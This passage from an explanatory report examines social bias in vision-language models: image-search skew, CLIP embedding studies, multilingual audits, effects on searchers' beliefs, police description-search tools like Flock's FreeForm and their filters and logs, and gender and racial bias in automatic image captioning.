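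| Target | Target share of men | Men's skew | Women's skew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50% | 0.47 | −0.92 |
| Share of men among working doctors | 60% | 0.29 | −0.69 |
| Share of men in the collection | 80% | 0 | 0 |

Equal shares are the usual choice, partly because they require no data. They make little sense for a query such as "female doctor", where a good engine should return only women, but Skew@k does not account for who the query is about.

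A target based on the population depends on which population is used. Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015), in *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, used American employment statistics, which would be wrong for a searcher in Finland. They set out three policies for a search engine but decline to choose between them: exaggerate stereotypes, match reality or balance the genders. Matching reality avoids misinforming anyone, but it shows a girl who searches for "engineer" mostly pictures of men.

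Shares in the collection are the best target for testing whether the model adds bias of its own. However, outsiders rarely know those shares, and Lazzaro and colleagues argue that a search system should behave fairly whatever its collection contains. Otherwise, a company could defend a results page of male doctors by pointing out that its collection has few photographs of female doctors. The other two targets describe what the searcher sees, so the choice of target should depend on what the tester wants to know.

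Lazzaro and colleagues also measured how a collection's gender balance affects search results. They built collections of 3,000 everyday photographs in which men made up 30%, 50% or 70% of the people, and searched them with captions, half of which belonged to pictures of women. They compared how often the top five results matched the gender of the person the caption described. With a standard CLIP model, the gap between captions about men and captions about women was 3.7 percentage points in the balanced collection. It grew to 15.1 points when 70% of the pictures showed men and to 23.6 points when 30% did. BLIP-2, a newer model, had smaller gaps but the same pattern. In this test, an unbalanced collection contributed more to the gap than the model's own bias did. However, the captions often mentioned gender, and the model's own associations can have more influence on a query that doesn't,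 such as "doctor".

### Whether biased embeddings produce biased results

Testing a model's embeddings is much easier than testing a search engine, so it would be useful to know whether one predicts the other. Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025), in *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, provide the most direct test. They used four sets of material:

- 6,000 portraits, 1,000 for each combination of Asian, Black or White with man or woman. The researchers made them by blending pairs of faces from the same group in the Chicago Face Database.
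- 900 photographs of animals, objects, scenes and people, which 822 volunteers had rated for pleasantness.
- About 20,000 English words with human ratings of pleasantness, placed in neutral sentences such as "This is the word happy."
- 864 phrases naming a group, such as "Black woman", placed in the same sentences.

To measure bias in the embeddings, they used an association test. Take a portrait with embedding w, a set A of 25 sentences with the most pleasant words and a set B of 25 with the most unpleasant. The effect size is

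es(w, A, B) = [ mean_{a∈A} cos(w, a) − mean_{b∈B} cos(w, b) ] / std_{x∈A∪B} cos(w, x)

A portrait's score is its average similarity to the pleasant sentences minus its average similarity to the unpleasant ones, divided by the standard deviation of all 50 similarities to put portraits on a common scale. A positive score means that the model places the portrait closer to the pleasant sentences.

The researchers then used the same portrait as a query, retrieved the 500 sentences that scored highest and averaged the pleasantness of their words. They repeated this for 1,000 portraits of one group, such as Black women, and calculated the rank correlation between the portraits' association scores and these averages. A high correlation means that faces with worse association scores also tend to retrieve sentences with less pleasant words.

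They ran eight such experiments, four to retrieve text from pictures and four to do the reverse, on two sizes of CLIP and on BLIP-2. The resulting 114 analyses had an average correlation of 0.83, with a standard deviation of 0.10. The experiment most like an image search used the rated words as queries and counted how many of the top 500 portraits came from each group. Its average correlation was 0.78.

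The embeddings associated some groups with pleasantness much more than others. Averaged over the experiments and standardised, the association was −1.43 for Black women, −1.31 for Black men, about 0.45 for White men and women, and 1.21 for Asian women.

The average correlation of 0.83 is less impressive than it looks. Of the 114 analyses, 42 are baseline checks, such as whether pleasant pictures retrieve pleasant words, and do not test social bias. The main problem is that both measures come from the same similarities in the same embedding space. A face that lies closer to "happy" than to "sad" will retrieve "happy" first, so a high correlation is close to guaranteed. Ghate and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that the strength of the link varies by group. In one experiment with BLIP-2, it was 0.86 for White women but only 0.51 for Asian men. That variation is useful to know,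 but it doesn't make the high average surprising.

The correlations also compare portraits within a group, so they show that some Black women's portraits are associated with worse words than others. The association scores suggest that Black women would get worse results than White women, but the correlation of 0.83 does not measure that difference.

Ghate and colleagues say that their experiments do not fully establish causation. They also cite weaker results for fine-tuned models, which have been trained further for a particular task. Cabello and colleagues found in 2023 that bias in the embeddings of vision-language models did not consistently match bias on the tasks the models were fine-tuned for. Steed and colleagues found in 2022 that removing bias from language models before fine-tuning did little to reduce discriminatory results afterwards. The 2025 study therefore applies best to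 search engines that rank by raw similarity. If a company passes the embeddings to another model trained on users' clicks, that training may add bias or hide it.

The study's most quoted finding, that larger models pass on more bias, rests mainly on two models, CLIP B/32 and the larger CLIP L/14. In the baseline check with pleasant pictures and words, the correlation was as low as 0.80 for the smaller model and as high as 0.88 for the larger one. A higher correlation means that results follow the embeddings more closely, which is also what makes a large model accurate, but it doesn't mean that the embeddings are more biased. *SigLIP 2* reports less bias in larger models. On its measure of representation bias, where lower is better, the base-sized models scored between 16.6 and 20.0 and the next size up scored about 7. The two findings are compatible, since a large model could have less bias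 and still pass on all of it.

### Searches for "terrorist", "homemaker" and "CEO"

Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models*, tested searches more directly. They compiled So-B-IT, a list of 374 words covering subjects such as crime, jobs, health, religion and appearance. They put each word into a phrase such as "a photo of a terrorist", used the phrase to search the FairFace portraits and recorded the race and gender of the people in the top 100 results. A cropped face gives no evidence that somebody is a terrorist or a homemaker, so the ranking can reflect only what the model associates with a person's looks.

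The results for "terrorist" were mostly Middle Eastern men. For "homemaker", more than half of the pictures OpenCLIP returned showed Indian women, who would make up about 7% if all fourteen combinations of race and gender had equal shares. Searches for "CEO" returned White men, and searches for "farmer" returned Indian men. An audit of gender alone would have found that "homemaker" returns women but missed that it returns Indian women in particular.

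The researchers also calculated how many standard deviations each group's average similarity to a word was above everyone else's. For Middle Eastern people and "terrorist", the gap in OpenCLIP was 1.05. In the bell-curve example above, a gap of half a standard deviation made the top ten 85% male.

Some of the audit's other results are weaker. Hamidieh and colleagues list the crime-related word closest to each racial group: "felon" for Black people, "gang-related" for Latinos and "psychopath" for White people. But some word has to be closest to each group, even if the model barely distinguishes between groups. The gaps for these words were between 0.20 and 0.37, far below the gap for "terrorist".

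To compare models, Hamidieh and colleagues used normalised entropy, which is 1 if all groups have equal shares of the results and 0 if one group has them all. An 8-to-2 split between men and women gives 0.72. Of the four models they tested, OpenCLIP had the least racial bias and the most gender bias. A version of CLIP that other researchers had altered to reduce gender bias had the least gender bias and the most racial bias. Hamidieh and colleagues conclude that correcting one bias can worsen another. That may be true, but they compared the altered model with a CLIP of a different design (B/32 instead of B/16), so part of the difference may have existed before the alteration.

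Ordinary photo libraries contain more than cropped faces. Objects in a photo, such as a stethoscope or a tractor, would also affect its search ranking, so the person's appearance would probably matter less.

### Searches in other languages

Most of these tests used English, but people search in many languages. A multilingual model usually keeps CLIP's image encoder and replaces the text encoder, so the image embeddings stay the same and only the query embeddings change. Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025), in *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?*, audited such models in English, French, Spanish, Portuguese, Hindi, Xhosa, Turkish, Farsi, Finnish and Slovenian. They measured which labels the models gave to portraits, not how the models ranked portraits in a search, so their evidence about search is indirect.

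The published version of the study by Al Sahili and colleagues covers M-CLIP, NLLB-CLIP, CAPIVARA-CLIP and SigLIP 2. They report that every model had more gender skew than its English-only counterpart, and that languages with strong grammatical gender made all the biases worse. They also report that models with one text encoder for all languages carried English gender stereotypes into languages without grammatical gender. SigLIP 2 did better than the others on some stereotypes about character and status, but it associated certain groups with crime more strongly in Xhosa than in English.

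The detailed figures in the preprint, which covers the first three models, don't support all of this. NLLB-CLIP's gender skew for crime labels in English is 2.58 in the text, eleven times that of the English-only model, but 0.07 in the full table, which lists 2.58 as the racial skew. Contrary to the stated pattern, M-CLIP's gender skew for crime labels on FairFace is higher in English (0.87) than in Spanish, French and Slovenian (at most 0.14), all of which have grammatical gender.

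The table shows that results vary greatly between languages. CAPIVARA-CLIP's developers built it to improve search in languages such as Portuguese, Hindi and Xhosa. Its racial skew for crime labels was 3.84 in Hindi, the highest of the ten languages, and 0.24 in Portuguese, the lowest. NLLB-CLIP's skew reached 17.27 in Finnish, but that is a ratio of tiny shares, since the model appears to have given crime labels to only about 1% of the portraits in that language. The researchers had an AI model translate the queries and checked only a few of the translations, so errors there may explain some of the variation. Even so, a good result in English is weak evidence that a model is safe in Hindi.

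### What skewed results do to searchers' beliefs

Skewed search results do more harm if people believe them. The experiments on this question used Google Images or pages made from its results. None tested a search engine that the researchers identified as running on a vision-language model.

Kay and colleagues collected Google's top 100 images for each of 96 occupations in July 2013, eight years before OpenAI released CLIP, and kept the 45 whose pictures people could label reliably. The gender balance in the results was close to reality but slightly exaggerated. An occupation in which half the workers were women would have about 45% women in its results, and occupations dominated by one gender looked more one-sided than they were. People of an occupation's minority gender also tended to look less professional in the pictures, and Kay and colleagues call one version of this the "sexy construction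 worker problem". Skew@k would not detect this problem, because it counts people and does not measure how the pictures portray them.

To test the effect of search results on beliefs, Kay and colleagues asked participants what percentage of workers in various occupations were women. Two weeks later they showed the same people search results with altered gender shares and asked again. In their statistical model, each extra percentage point of women in the results raised the estimate by 0.07 points, so going from 20% women to 50% would raise it by about two points. This is usually summarised as a shift of about 7%, which is easy to misread. A person's earlier opinion had more than ten times as much weight. The effect was real but small, and the researchers measured it immediately after participants saw a single page of results. They suggest that years of exposure might have a larger effect,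 but their experiment could not test this.

In another of the team's experiments, participants gave higher ratings to pages whose pictures matched an occupation's dominant gender, and preferred such pictures for a business presentation. An engine that learns from clicks could therefore become more skewed even if its embeddings have no fault. *Representativeness and face-ism*, a study of gender bias in image search, cites evidence that people with sexist attitudes are less likely to recognise biased results, so complaints may not correct the skew.

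For *Online images amplify gender bias* (2024), Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues collected Google's top 100 images in August 2020 for each of 3,495 occupations and social roles, and paid 6,392 people to label the gender of the faces. Across the 685 occupations that they could match with American census data, men averaged about 54% of workers and 57.5% of the faces in the images.

Their experiment had 423 participants. One group searched Google Images for 22 occupations and uploaded a picture of each, and another searched Google News for 22 occupations and uploaded a written description of each. A control group looked up unrelated things such as apples and guitars. After each search, participants rated which gender they associated with an occupation, from −1 for women to 1 for men. Ignoring direction, these associations were 0.06 stronger in the image group than in either of the others.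 The difference was much larger for some occupations. The average rating for "model" was −0.32 in the news group and −0.62 in the image group.

The participants also took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people pair men with science and women with the liberal arts. The image group showed more implicit bias than the control group, and a difference remained three days later. But the gap between the image and text groups was not statistically significant, and psychologists dispute how reliable the test is. Guilbeault and colleagues call this result only suggestive.

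Guilbeault and colleagues compared pictures with text, and a picture of a person nearly always reveals an apparent gender while a sentence often doesn't. Their experiment had no group that saw gender-balanced pictures, so it does not show how much a fairer ranking would help. Kay and colleagues did vary the proportions of men and women in the pictures, and found a small effect.

Later work has concentrated on the images themselves. The Springer Nature news release *AI picks up gender and age stereotypes found online* describes an analysis by Guilbeault and colleagues of nearly 1.4 million images from Google, Wikipedia and other platforms, in which women appeared younger than men across occupations and social roles. In *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022) report that the results of a Google image search for "person" varied by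 country, with about 90% men in Hungary and Turkey but about equal numbers of men and women in Iceland and Finland.

The findings about beliefs should still apply even though the search engines studied are old, because a page with eight male doctors should affect a viewer in the same way whether a vision-language model or an older system ranked it. The 2013 and 2020 figures are more limited evidence of the scale of the problem today, because they describe what Google returned then. Tests of CLIP and related models show what those models rank first in researchers' collections, but a commercial engine may add other signals or adjust the ranking before anyone sees it.

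## Police and security search by written description

Searching camera footage by description works much like searching a photo library, but the people in the footage are mostly strangers who don't know about the search. The main police example is Flock's FreeForm, which accepts descriptions such as "man in blue shirt and cowboy hat" and returns clips of people who seem to fit. An officer can also leave a description running as an alert.

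Flock hasn't named the model behind FreeForm, so outsiders can't know exactly how it matches words to clips. Verkada, an American company that sells security cameras to shops, factories and hospitals, has explained its search tool in much more detail.

### From a description to a list of clips

Verkada's *Scaling Natural-Language Video Search* describes a system built on an open-source version of CLIP. Most of the work happens before anyone types a query. When a camera detects a person or a vehicle, the software crops the picture to that object. The image encoder turns the crop into an embedding, and the system files it by customer, date and time. It takes in more than 800 million embeddings a day. A search then runs as follows:

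1. The software adds words such as "a photo of" to the query, because the captions in CLIP's training data contained such phrases.
2. The text encoder turns the query into an embedding.
3. The system narrows the footage to the times, cameras and type of object that the user wants.
4. It compares the query with every crop that remains.
5. It examines how the scores are distributed, sets a cut-off for that query and shows the crops above it.

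The cut-off for a match determines how many wrong people appear in the results. In a 2024 white paper, Verkada says it chose higher recall (the share of matching clips that a search finds) over higher precision (the share of returned clips that match). The company reasons that a missed clip can harm an investigation more than a wrong one, and that users can discard the wrong ones themselves.

Anyone can see whether a man in a clip is wearing a cowboy hat, but an officer can't tell from the hat whether he is the man the witness saw. The officer also can't see the clips that the search missed. If the software finds people with dark skin less reliably in poor light, those clips may include one of a Black child the police are looking for.

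According to the white paper, the model is OpenCLIP, with 2.5 billion parameters and over two billion image-text training pairs. Two smaller OpenCLIP models trained on about as many pairs labelled most of the Black men in the Chicago portraits "criminal". Those rates don't apply to a model several times larger, and Verkada may have replaced the model since. But the company warned that results could be "inaccurate, inappropriate or offensive" because the model had learned from the internet.

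### How it differs from face recognition and number-plate reading

A number-plate reader looks for a plate number registered to one vehicle. Face recognition compares a face with stored pictures of known people and suggests a name. A description search returns everyone who appears to fit the description, without naming them.

Thomas (2026), in *Understanding Flock's Testing and Development Program*, a post on the company's blog, says that officers can search for people only on Flock's video cameras, not its plate readers. News reports about Flock often cite a figure of 120,000 cameras, but these are mostly plate readers, so the figure overstates how many cameras officers can use to search for a person.

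Flock Safety presents the lack of a name in FreeForm searches as a safeguard. *How AI video search helps healthcare security* says that FreeForm does not use face recognition, is not designed to identify a specific person, and relies on clothing, accessories and vehicles. This gives people some protection, since an officer can't upload a protester's portrait and get an identity back. However, FreeForm shows clips of people and vehicles in the same interface, so an officer could follow a man in a blue shirt to his car and read the plate.

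A description is also much less specific than a plate or a face. If a plate reader misreads a letter, the error can be checked against the actual plate. But a hundred people may correctly match "man in blue shirt", even though all but one of them have nothing to do with the case.

Police also have reason to like such tools because laws against face recognition may not cover them. Biometric Update's *US police tracking people using AI that identifies non-biometric attributes* describes Veritone's product Track, which follows people by gender, hair, body size, clothing and accessories.

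### What officers search for

The Flock records that 404 Media reviewed in July 2026 include searches for someone on a skateboard, a person in a construction hat and an orange vest, and a "heavy-set male" in a black and white hat. Some searches covered many hundreds of cameras at once. Some mentioned the person's race or signs of their politics.

"Heavy-set male" describes a body, so the company's description of the search as based on clothing and accessories is incomplete. The orange vest raises a different problem because that description fits everybody on a building site.

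A search that mentions race is not necessarily profiling. Witnesses often mention race, so an officer searching for a white woman with a particular coat and bag may only be repeating a witness's description. Searches based mostly on race are more worrying because they return people of that race who happened to walk past. A list of queries without the case files is not enough to tell how many searches were profiling and how many repeated a witness's description.

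### Watch lists and relevance feedback

In September 2026, WIRED's reporters reconstructed part of Flock's interface from the code that Flock sends to officers' browsers. TechRadar's *Flock's AI search tool for police officers has been reverse engineered* summarises their findings. One tool, an "AI-powered watch list", lets police mark part of a city and have the video cameras there watch continuously until someone fits a description, such as "person wearing scrubs".

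The doctor at the bus stop, with her white coat and stethoscope, would probably score well for "person wearing scrubs", as would most people leaving the hospital at the end of a shift. An officer searching old footage has time to compare clips, whereas an alert about someone who is there now encourages a quick response. Flock advertises these alerts under the heading "Get Alerts When Your Suspect Appears", although the text below it refers only to "potentially relevant matches".

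WIRED also found that officers can rate results for relevance, and that the software uses the ratings to refine the results. Flock has not published its method, but a common one averages the embeddings of the results a user approves, adds part of that average to the query's embedding, and searches again. The new query reflects whatever the approved images have in common, whether or not the officer intended it. If an officer approves three clips for "man in grey hoodie" and all three show young Black men, the next results are likely to show more young Black men, even though the officer's query did not mention race or age.

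The interface warns officers that AI can make mistakes, but TechRadar objects that officers have no real way to judge how inaccurate the results are. An officer can check by eye whether someone is wearing a hoodie, but can't tell from a general warning how often the software is wrong or which people it is wrong about.

### How false matches can fall on one group

Even a very low error rate produces many wrong matches when a search covers a lot of footage. In an invented example, cameras have recorded 200,000 clips of people, and a quarter of the clips show members of group B. A search wrongly returns 0.2% of those clips and 0.1% of the rest.

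The search returns 150 wrong clips of people outside group B (0.1% of 150,000) and 100 of people in group B (0.2% of 50,000). Group B appears in 25% of the footage but accounts for 40% of the false matches. If the wanted person appears in five clips and the search finds them all, about 2% of the results show the right person.

In general, if group B makes up a share f of the clips, and the false-match rates are r_B for group B and r_O for others, then

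group B's share of false matches = f r_B / ( f r_B + (1 − f) r_O )

The formula separates the effect of the model from the effect of camera location. Throughout the table, the rate for other people is 0.1% and the total is 200,000 clips.

| Group B's share of clips | False-match rate for B | False matches, others | False matches, B | B's share of false matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.1% | 150 | 50 | 25% |
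| 25% | 0.2% | 150 | 100 | 40% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 50% | 0.2% | 100 | 200 | 67% |

Putting more cameras in group B's neighbourhoods can therefore increase its false matches as much as a biased model can. In the third row, the model treats both groups identically, yet group B has twice as many false matches as in the first row. The same person can also appear in many clips. Somebody who walks past the same camera on the way to work every day has a chance of a false match each time.

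Officers will discard some of the wrong clips. If they discard nine in ten regardless of group, 25 remain in the original example and ten of them show group B, so its share is still 40%. A watch list keeps producing false alerts for as long as it runs. With the same rates and mix of people, cameras that record 20,000 clips a day would produce 25 false alerts daily.

A small bias in a model is enough to double the error rate for one group. If each group's scores follow a bell curve with the same spread, and one cut-off applies to everyone, a gap of about a fifth of a standard deviation between the averages can mean an error rate of 0.1% for one group and 0.2% for the other. With a gap of half a standard deviation, the higher rate is nearly 0.5%.

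The real rates are unknown. No public test of accuracy by race, gender or any other group has been found for FreeForm or Verkada's search. Flock's product page gives no accuracy figures. Verkada's white paper says that recall is higher than precision on average, but that comparison doesn't show how high either is or how they vary between groups. The evidence that these products treat groups unequally is therefore indirect. It comes from tests of related models, mostly with portraits and loaded words, whereas officers search grainy footage for hats and backpacks. The products could be better than those tests suggest, but their makers have published no figures that would show it.

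### Why blocking a word does not remove bias

According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Verkada AI-powered search*, Verkada blocks searches that use subjective terms or terms about race, ethnicity or nationality. TechRadar reports that the search terms Flock blocks include those related to race, ethnicity and religion.

That appears to conflict with the searches mentioning race that 404 Media found. Flock may have added the block later, the filter may miss some phrasings, or the records may include searches that the software refused.

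Thomas gives a slightly different account of Flock's rules. Searches for slurs, sexual innuendo or people's names return nothing. Searches that might touch on freedom of speech, religion or assembly bring up a warning, and if the officer goes ahead, the search goes to a superior for review. But Thomas also says searches for "Star of David" or "Japanese flag" should return no results, and that the filter blocked "Star of David" in a demonstration. The post doesn't explain which of these searches get a warning and which are blocked.

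Records from Dunwoody, Georgia, show how the filter handled searches in late 2025. *Who Is Flock Intelligence?*, published by HaveIBeenFlocked, a site that campaigns against the cameras, examined 606 searches by an account connected with Flock, not by police. The filter blocked "crazy looking car". It warned about "vehicle with trump bumper sticker" but let the search run. It allowed searches for people using "yellow backpack" and "white t-shirt" without a warning.

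Blocking subjective words is probably the most useful of these measures. If match scores follow a bell curve, the gap that Hamidieh and colleagues found in OpenCLIP between Middle Eastern faces and others for "terrorist" would raise the false-match rate from 0.1% to about 2%. Nobody can tell from a picture whether someone is a terrorist, so no investigation needs that query, and blocking it would not hinder the police.

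Blocking the names of racial groups in search queries is a limited safeguard because it doesn't change the bias in the model's embeddings. The model scores the whole cropped image of a person, including skin, hair and build. Two people in the same hoodie can therefore get different scores for "person in a hoodie" if the training captions used "hoodie" more often for people who look like one of them.

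Ordinary words for clothing or hair can also single out a group. A search for "turban" or "headscarf" returns mostly members of particular religions, and "dreadlocks" returns mostly Black people. A filter could block these words too, but police sometimes need to find a man in a turban, and blocking every garment or hairstyle associated with some group would leave them few search terms.

A search can also single out a group by location, even if the description doesn't hint at the group. FreeForm lets users filter by camera zone, so "man with a bag" becomes a search for Muslims if the only camera selected is outside a mosque on a Friday. Flock is also testing a separate tool, OS Investigate. The Next Web's *Flock built an AI tool that lets police search for people* reports WIRED's finding that 14 of the tool's prompts need no plate, name or physical description, only a place, a period and a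 pattern of behaviour. Another prompt finds people arrested more than twice in two years and maps their homes. If police have arrested one group more readily in the past, that group will be over-represented on the map.

Blocking searches by race can even make profiling harder to detect. An officer who wants only Black men can type "man in red jacket" and ignore everyone else in the results, and the log will record only a harmless query.

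### Anti-Roma terms in plate searches

The companies rely on logs as a safeguard against misuse. The best evidence on whether this works comes from plate searches, for which officers have to give a reason. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, obtained Flock's audit logs and found that more than 80 American law enforcement agencies had used stereotyping language about Romani people in searches between June 2024 and October 2025. Officers ran hundreds of searches with reasons such as "roma" or an anti-Roma slur, often without mentioning a crime. The sheriff's office in Lake County, Illinois, gave the slur followed by "scam" as its reason for three searches across 14,467 plate readers.

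Officers typed these words into the box for a search's reason, and the findings don't suggest that any model associated Roma with crime. Some departments told EFF that the searches were part of particular investigations. Police in Irvine, California, cited a series of organised thefts, and police in Palos Heights, Illinois, cited a single suspected contracting fraud. Both accepted that the wording should change. Fairfax County, Virginia, defended its wording, saying that detectives had to use the terms already attached to a case.

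Those explanations may be accurate for many of the searches, but they don't explain the lack of oversight. The searches ran through the systems of thousands of departments, and EFF found no sign that any of them had objected. An officer who thinks of fraud as a Roma crime could also search video for "woman in a long skirt and headscarf", a query that would look even less suspicious in a log.

EFF also cites figures from Oak Park, Illinois, where 84% of the drivers police stopped in Flock-related incidents were Black, compared with 19% of residents. The comparison probably isn't exact, because drivers passing through a town may differ from its residents. Still, the figures show that outcomes can be very unequal with a system that only reads plates.

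### What police and civil-liberties groups say

The strongest argument for these tools is that they help police find people. *From missing children to homicide suspects* (Roebuck, 2026) describes a public collection of more than 3,000 cases in which police used Flock's products to find suspects, vehicles and missing people. For the family of a missing child, one success may outweigh many wasted minutes for strangers. But Flock's collection covers all its products and includes only successes, so it can't show how often description searches helped or how often they led officers to the wrong person.

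The claim that these tools save time is easier to believe. An operator from the Elk Grove police says on Flock's product page that looking for a car could mean going through 6,000 results, and that FreeForm reduced them to three. A wrong result in a car search is unlikely to upset anyone until an officer stops the driver. The example also doesn't show whether the right car was among the results left out.

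Police can add that a match is only a lead, which a person has to check. That rule is reasonable, but officers don't always follow similar ones. Fortune's *Police continue to use facial recognition software despite evidence of racial bias* (2025) reports that many departments forbid arrests based on a face-recognition match alone, but that officers in many of those departments make such arrests anyway.

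Civil-liberties groups object to the scale of these searches as well as their errors. The Maine branch of the American Civil Liberties Union compares Flock's cameras to an army of officers on every block who note people's clothes, read their tattoos and record their demographic data. More accurate searches would not address the objection to scale, and might strengthen it.

Thomas says that Flock permanently logs all searches and that agencies can audit them. In August 2026 the company also announced automatic lockouts for unusual activity and a requirement that officers attach a case code to each search. The ACLU (2026) points out that officers got round an earlier requirement to give a reason by typing "investigation" or "hehehe". Flock says that its audit tool has led departments to identify more misuse. The ACLU replies that nobody outside the company has evaluated the tool, and that without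 knowing how many officers misuse the system, nobody can tell whether the tool catches 95% of them or 5%.

The ACLU is mainly discussing plate readers, but its point applies equally to searches for people. Logs are useful only if someone reads them, and journalists and campaigners have found most of the problems so far. 404 Media's *Police unmask millions of surveillance targets because of Flock redaction error* reports that Flock has severely cut the information in its audit logs, which will make their work harder.

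## How automatic captions misdescribe people

People often read or hear an automatic caption without seeing the picture, whether in a database, in a list of search results or through a screen reader, so they can't check it the way an officer can check a clip from a camera search.

### How a captioner chooses each word

A captioning model predicts each word from the image, the preceding words and the word patterns it learned in training. After "a man riding a", "motorcycle" is fairly likely to come next, even without the image.

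A simplified calculation shows why habit wins when the image is unclear. Suppose the training captions mention men three times as often as women, roughly the ratio in the pictures used by Burns, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Women also Snowboard*. Then

odds of "man" over "woman" = 3 × (how strongly the image favours "man")

If a skier's clothes hide every clue to their gender, the image favours neither word and "man" has a probability of 75%. If the image favours "woman" by two to one, "man" is still more probable, at 60%. "Woman" becomes the more probable word only when the image favours it by more than three to one. A captioner that always picks the most probable word will therefore write "man" for all of the skiers whose gender is unclear, rather than for three-quarters of them. Researchers use the term "bias amplification" for this exaggeration of an imbalance in the training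 data.

Models also learn to guess because the human captions they are trained on contain guesses. Burns and colleagues noticed that the people who wrote these captions called a snowboarder a "man" even when nothing in the picture confirmed it.

### Four kinds of error

The photograph of the doctor at the bus stop could get any of these captions:

| Error | Caption | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
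| Wrong identity | "A nurse waiting for a bus" | She is a doctor. A wrong gender or race would be the same kind of error. |
| Stereotyped detail | "A woman with a handbag waiting for a bus" | She has no handbag, but captions about women often mention one. |
| Unsupported inference | "An exhausted woman waiting for a bus after a hard shift" | The picture doesn't show how she feels or what her day was like. |
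| Omission | "A person at a bus stop" | This is true, but it leaves out the white coat and stethoscope. |

Reducing one error can increase another. A captioner that writes "person" instead of "woman" will misgender fewer people but leave out more information. A longer caption leaves out less but can include more invented details.

### Gender guessed from the surroundings

Burns and colleagues tested a captioner on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, each with five captions written by people. They counted a picture as showing a woman if at least one of these captions said "woman" and none said "man", and the reverse for men. They also built a corrected version of the captioner, Equalizer. The table shows the percentage of machine captions with each outcome.

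| Captioner | Pictures of | Right gender | Wrong gender | No gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Women | 46.3 | 34.1 | 19.6 |
| Standard | Men | 75.1 | 4.2 | 20.7 |
| Equalizer | Women | 57.4 | 13.0 | 29.6 |
| Equalizer | Men | 59.0 | 4.6 | 36.4 |

The standard captioner described women as men in a third of cases and seldom made the opposite mistake. The objects in an image affected whether it used male or female words. When people described someone with a motorcycle, they used a male word 40% of the time, while the captioner did so 81% of the time. For someone with an umbrella, people used a female word 40% of the time and the captioner did so 64% of the time.

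Human captions of kitchen pictures mentioned nearly as many women as men, but the automatic captions mentioned only about 59 women for every 100 men. The captioner's general tendency to write "man" seems to have outweighed any link between women and kitchens.

Two further tests suggest that the captioner often relied on something other than the person. Burns and colleagues blocked out parts of each picture to find the region that most affected the words "man" and "woman", which lay on the person in only 43% of cases. When they blanked out the people, the captioner still used male words more than three times as often as female ones. Training it on equal numbers of women and men hardly helped, and it still misgendered 33.8% of the women.

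Equalizer's training used copies of the pictures with the people blanked out. The training penalised any difference between the probabilities of "man" and "woman" in those copies, and rewarded a confident correct choice in the originals. The share of women described with the wrong gender fell by 21 percentage points. About half of that drop came from captions that now gave the correct gender, and the other half from captions that no longer gave one.

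Some of the errors may be disagreements with a human guess about gender. In *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning*, Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky (2021) asked online workers to judge the people in COCO directly, then compared their answers with gender labels derived from captions. About a third of the pictures they compared could not reliably be given a single gender label, for instance because the person was too small. But the two methods disagreed outright on only 1.4%, so this doesn't explain the gap between women and men.

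### Skin colour and choice of words

Zhao and colleagues mainly wanted to compare captions by skin colour. Three workers rated the skin colour of each of 28,315 people. Lighter-skinned people outnumbered darker-skinned people by about 7.5 to one, and only 226 of 15,762 pictures mainly showed a darker-skinned woman.

The human annotators already treated white people as the norm. They mentioned race for 0.54% of people who appeared to be Black and 0.03% of those who appeared to be white, an 18-fold difference. Some captions contained racial slurs.

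Zhao and colleagues then trained six captioners on COCO. Four of them scored two to three points higher on pictures of lighter-skinned people, on a quality measure where they all scored above 90. Another measure, which checks whether a caption names the right objects and attributes, showed no noticeable gap. This is some evidence that the captioners did not omit more from pictures of darker-skinned people.

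Racial and cultural terms were rare in the machine captions, but often wrong. One captioning system used them for 14 of about 11,000 pictures, and no human caption had mentioned race or culture for ten of those 14. It described people watching a horse and carriage as "a group of indians".

The pictures of darker-skinned and lighter-skinned people differed in content, with the darker-skinned people more often outdoors. To control for this, Zhao and colleagues hid the people in the pictures, matched each picture of a darker-skinned person with a similar one of a lighter-skinned person, and kept the 876 pictures in the closest pairs. They then tested whether a classifier could tell the two groups apart from common words in the captions. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, it scored 61.8 with the human captions and between 62.8 and 68.0 with the machine-generated ones.

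The captions therefore differed even when the scenes were alike, though Zhao and colleagues give a mild example, in which one captioner tended to write "road" for darker-skinned people and "street" for lighter-skinned ones. Their warning that newer captioners are more biased has weak support, because the margins of error overlap and Oscar, one of the newest systems, scored lower on this test than the oldest.

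### LIC: bias in the rest of the sentence

Counting wrong gender words misses a stereotype elsewhere in the caption. Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia (2022), in *Quantifying Societal Bias Amplification in Image Captioning*, developed a measure called LIC (Leakage for Image Captioning) to find it. For gender, it works as follows:

1. Replace every word that reveals gender with a marker, so that a caption reads "a ___ in a white dress holding an umbrella".
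2. Train a classifier to predict, from the masked machine captions, whether each picture shows a woman or a man.
3. Run the classifier on new captions. Score each correct prediction by the classifier's confidence and each wrong one as zero, then average the scores.
4. Repeat this with human captions of the same pictures, after masking any words that the captioner never uses.
5. Subtract the human score from the machine score.

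In symbols, with s_i as the classifier's confidence about caption i, and c_i equal to 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong,

score = 100 × (1/N) Σ s_i c_i

LIC = machine score − human score

The test has equal numbers of women and men. If the captions contain no clues to gender, the classifier is right half the time with 50% confidence, which gives a score of 25. Suppose it classifies 70% of the machine captions correctly with an average confidence of 70%, for a score of 49, and the human captions score 39. LIC is the difference, 10, and a positive value means the captioner has added bias.

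Hirota and colleagues applied LIC to nine captioners, including their own retrained versions of the standard captioner and Equalizer from 2018. Five of the results were:

| Captioner | Captions with the wrong gender (%) | LIC |
|---|---|---|
| NIC | 14.3 | 3.7 |
| Att2in | 4.1 | 7.6 |
| OSCAR | 1.4 | 9.2 |
| NIC+ (the standard captioner) | 12.9 | 7.2 |
| NIC+ with Equalizer | 7.7 | 11.8 |

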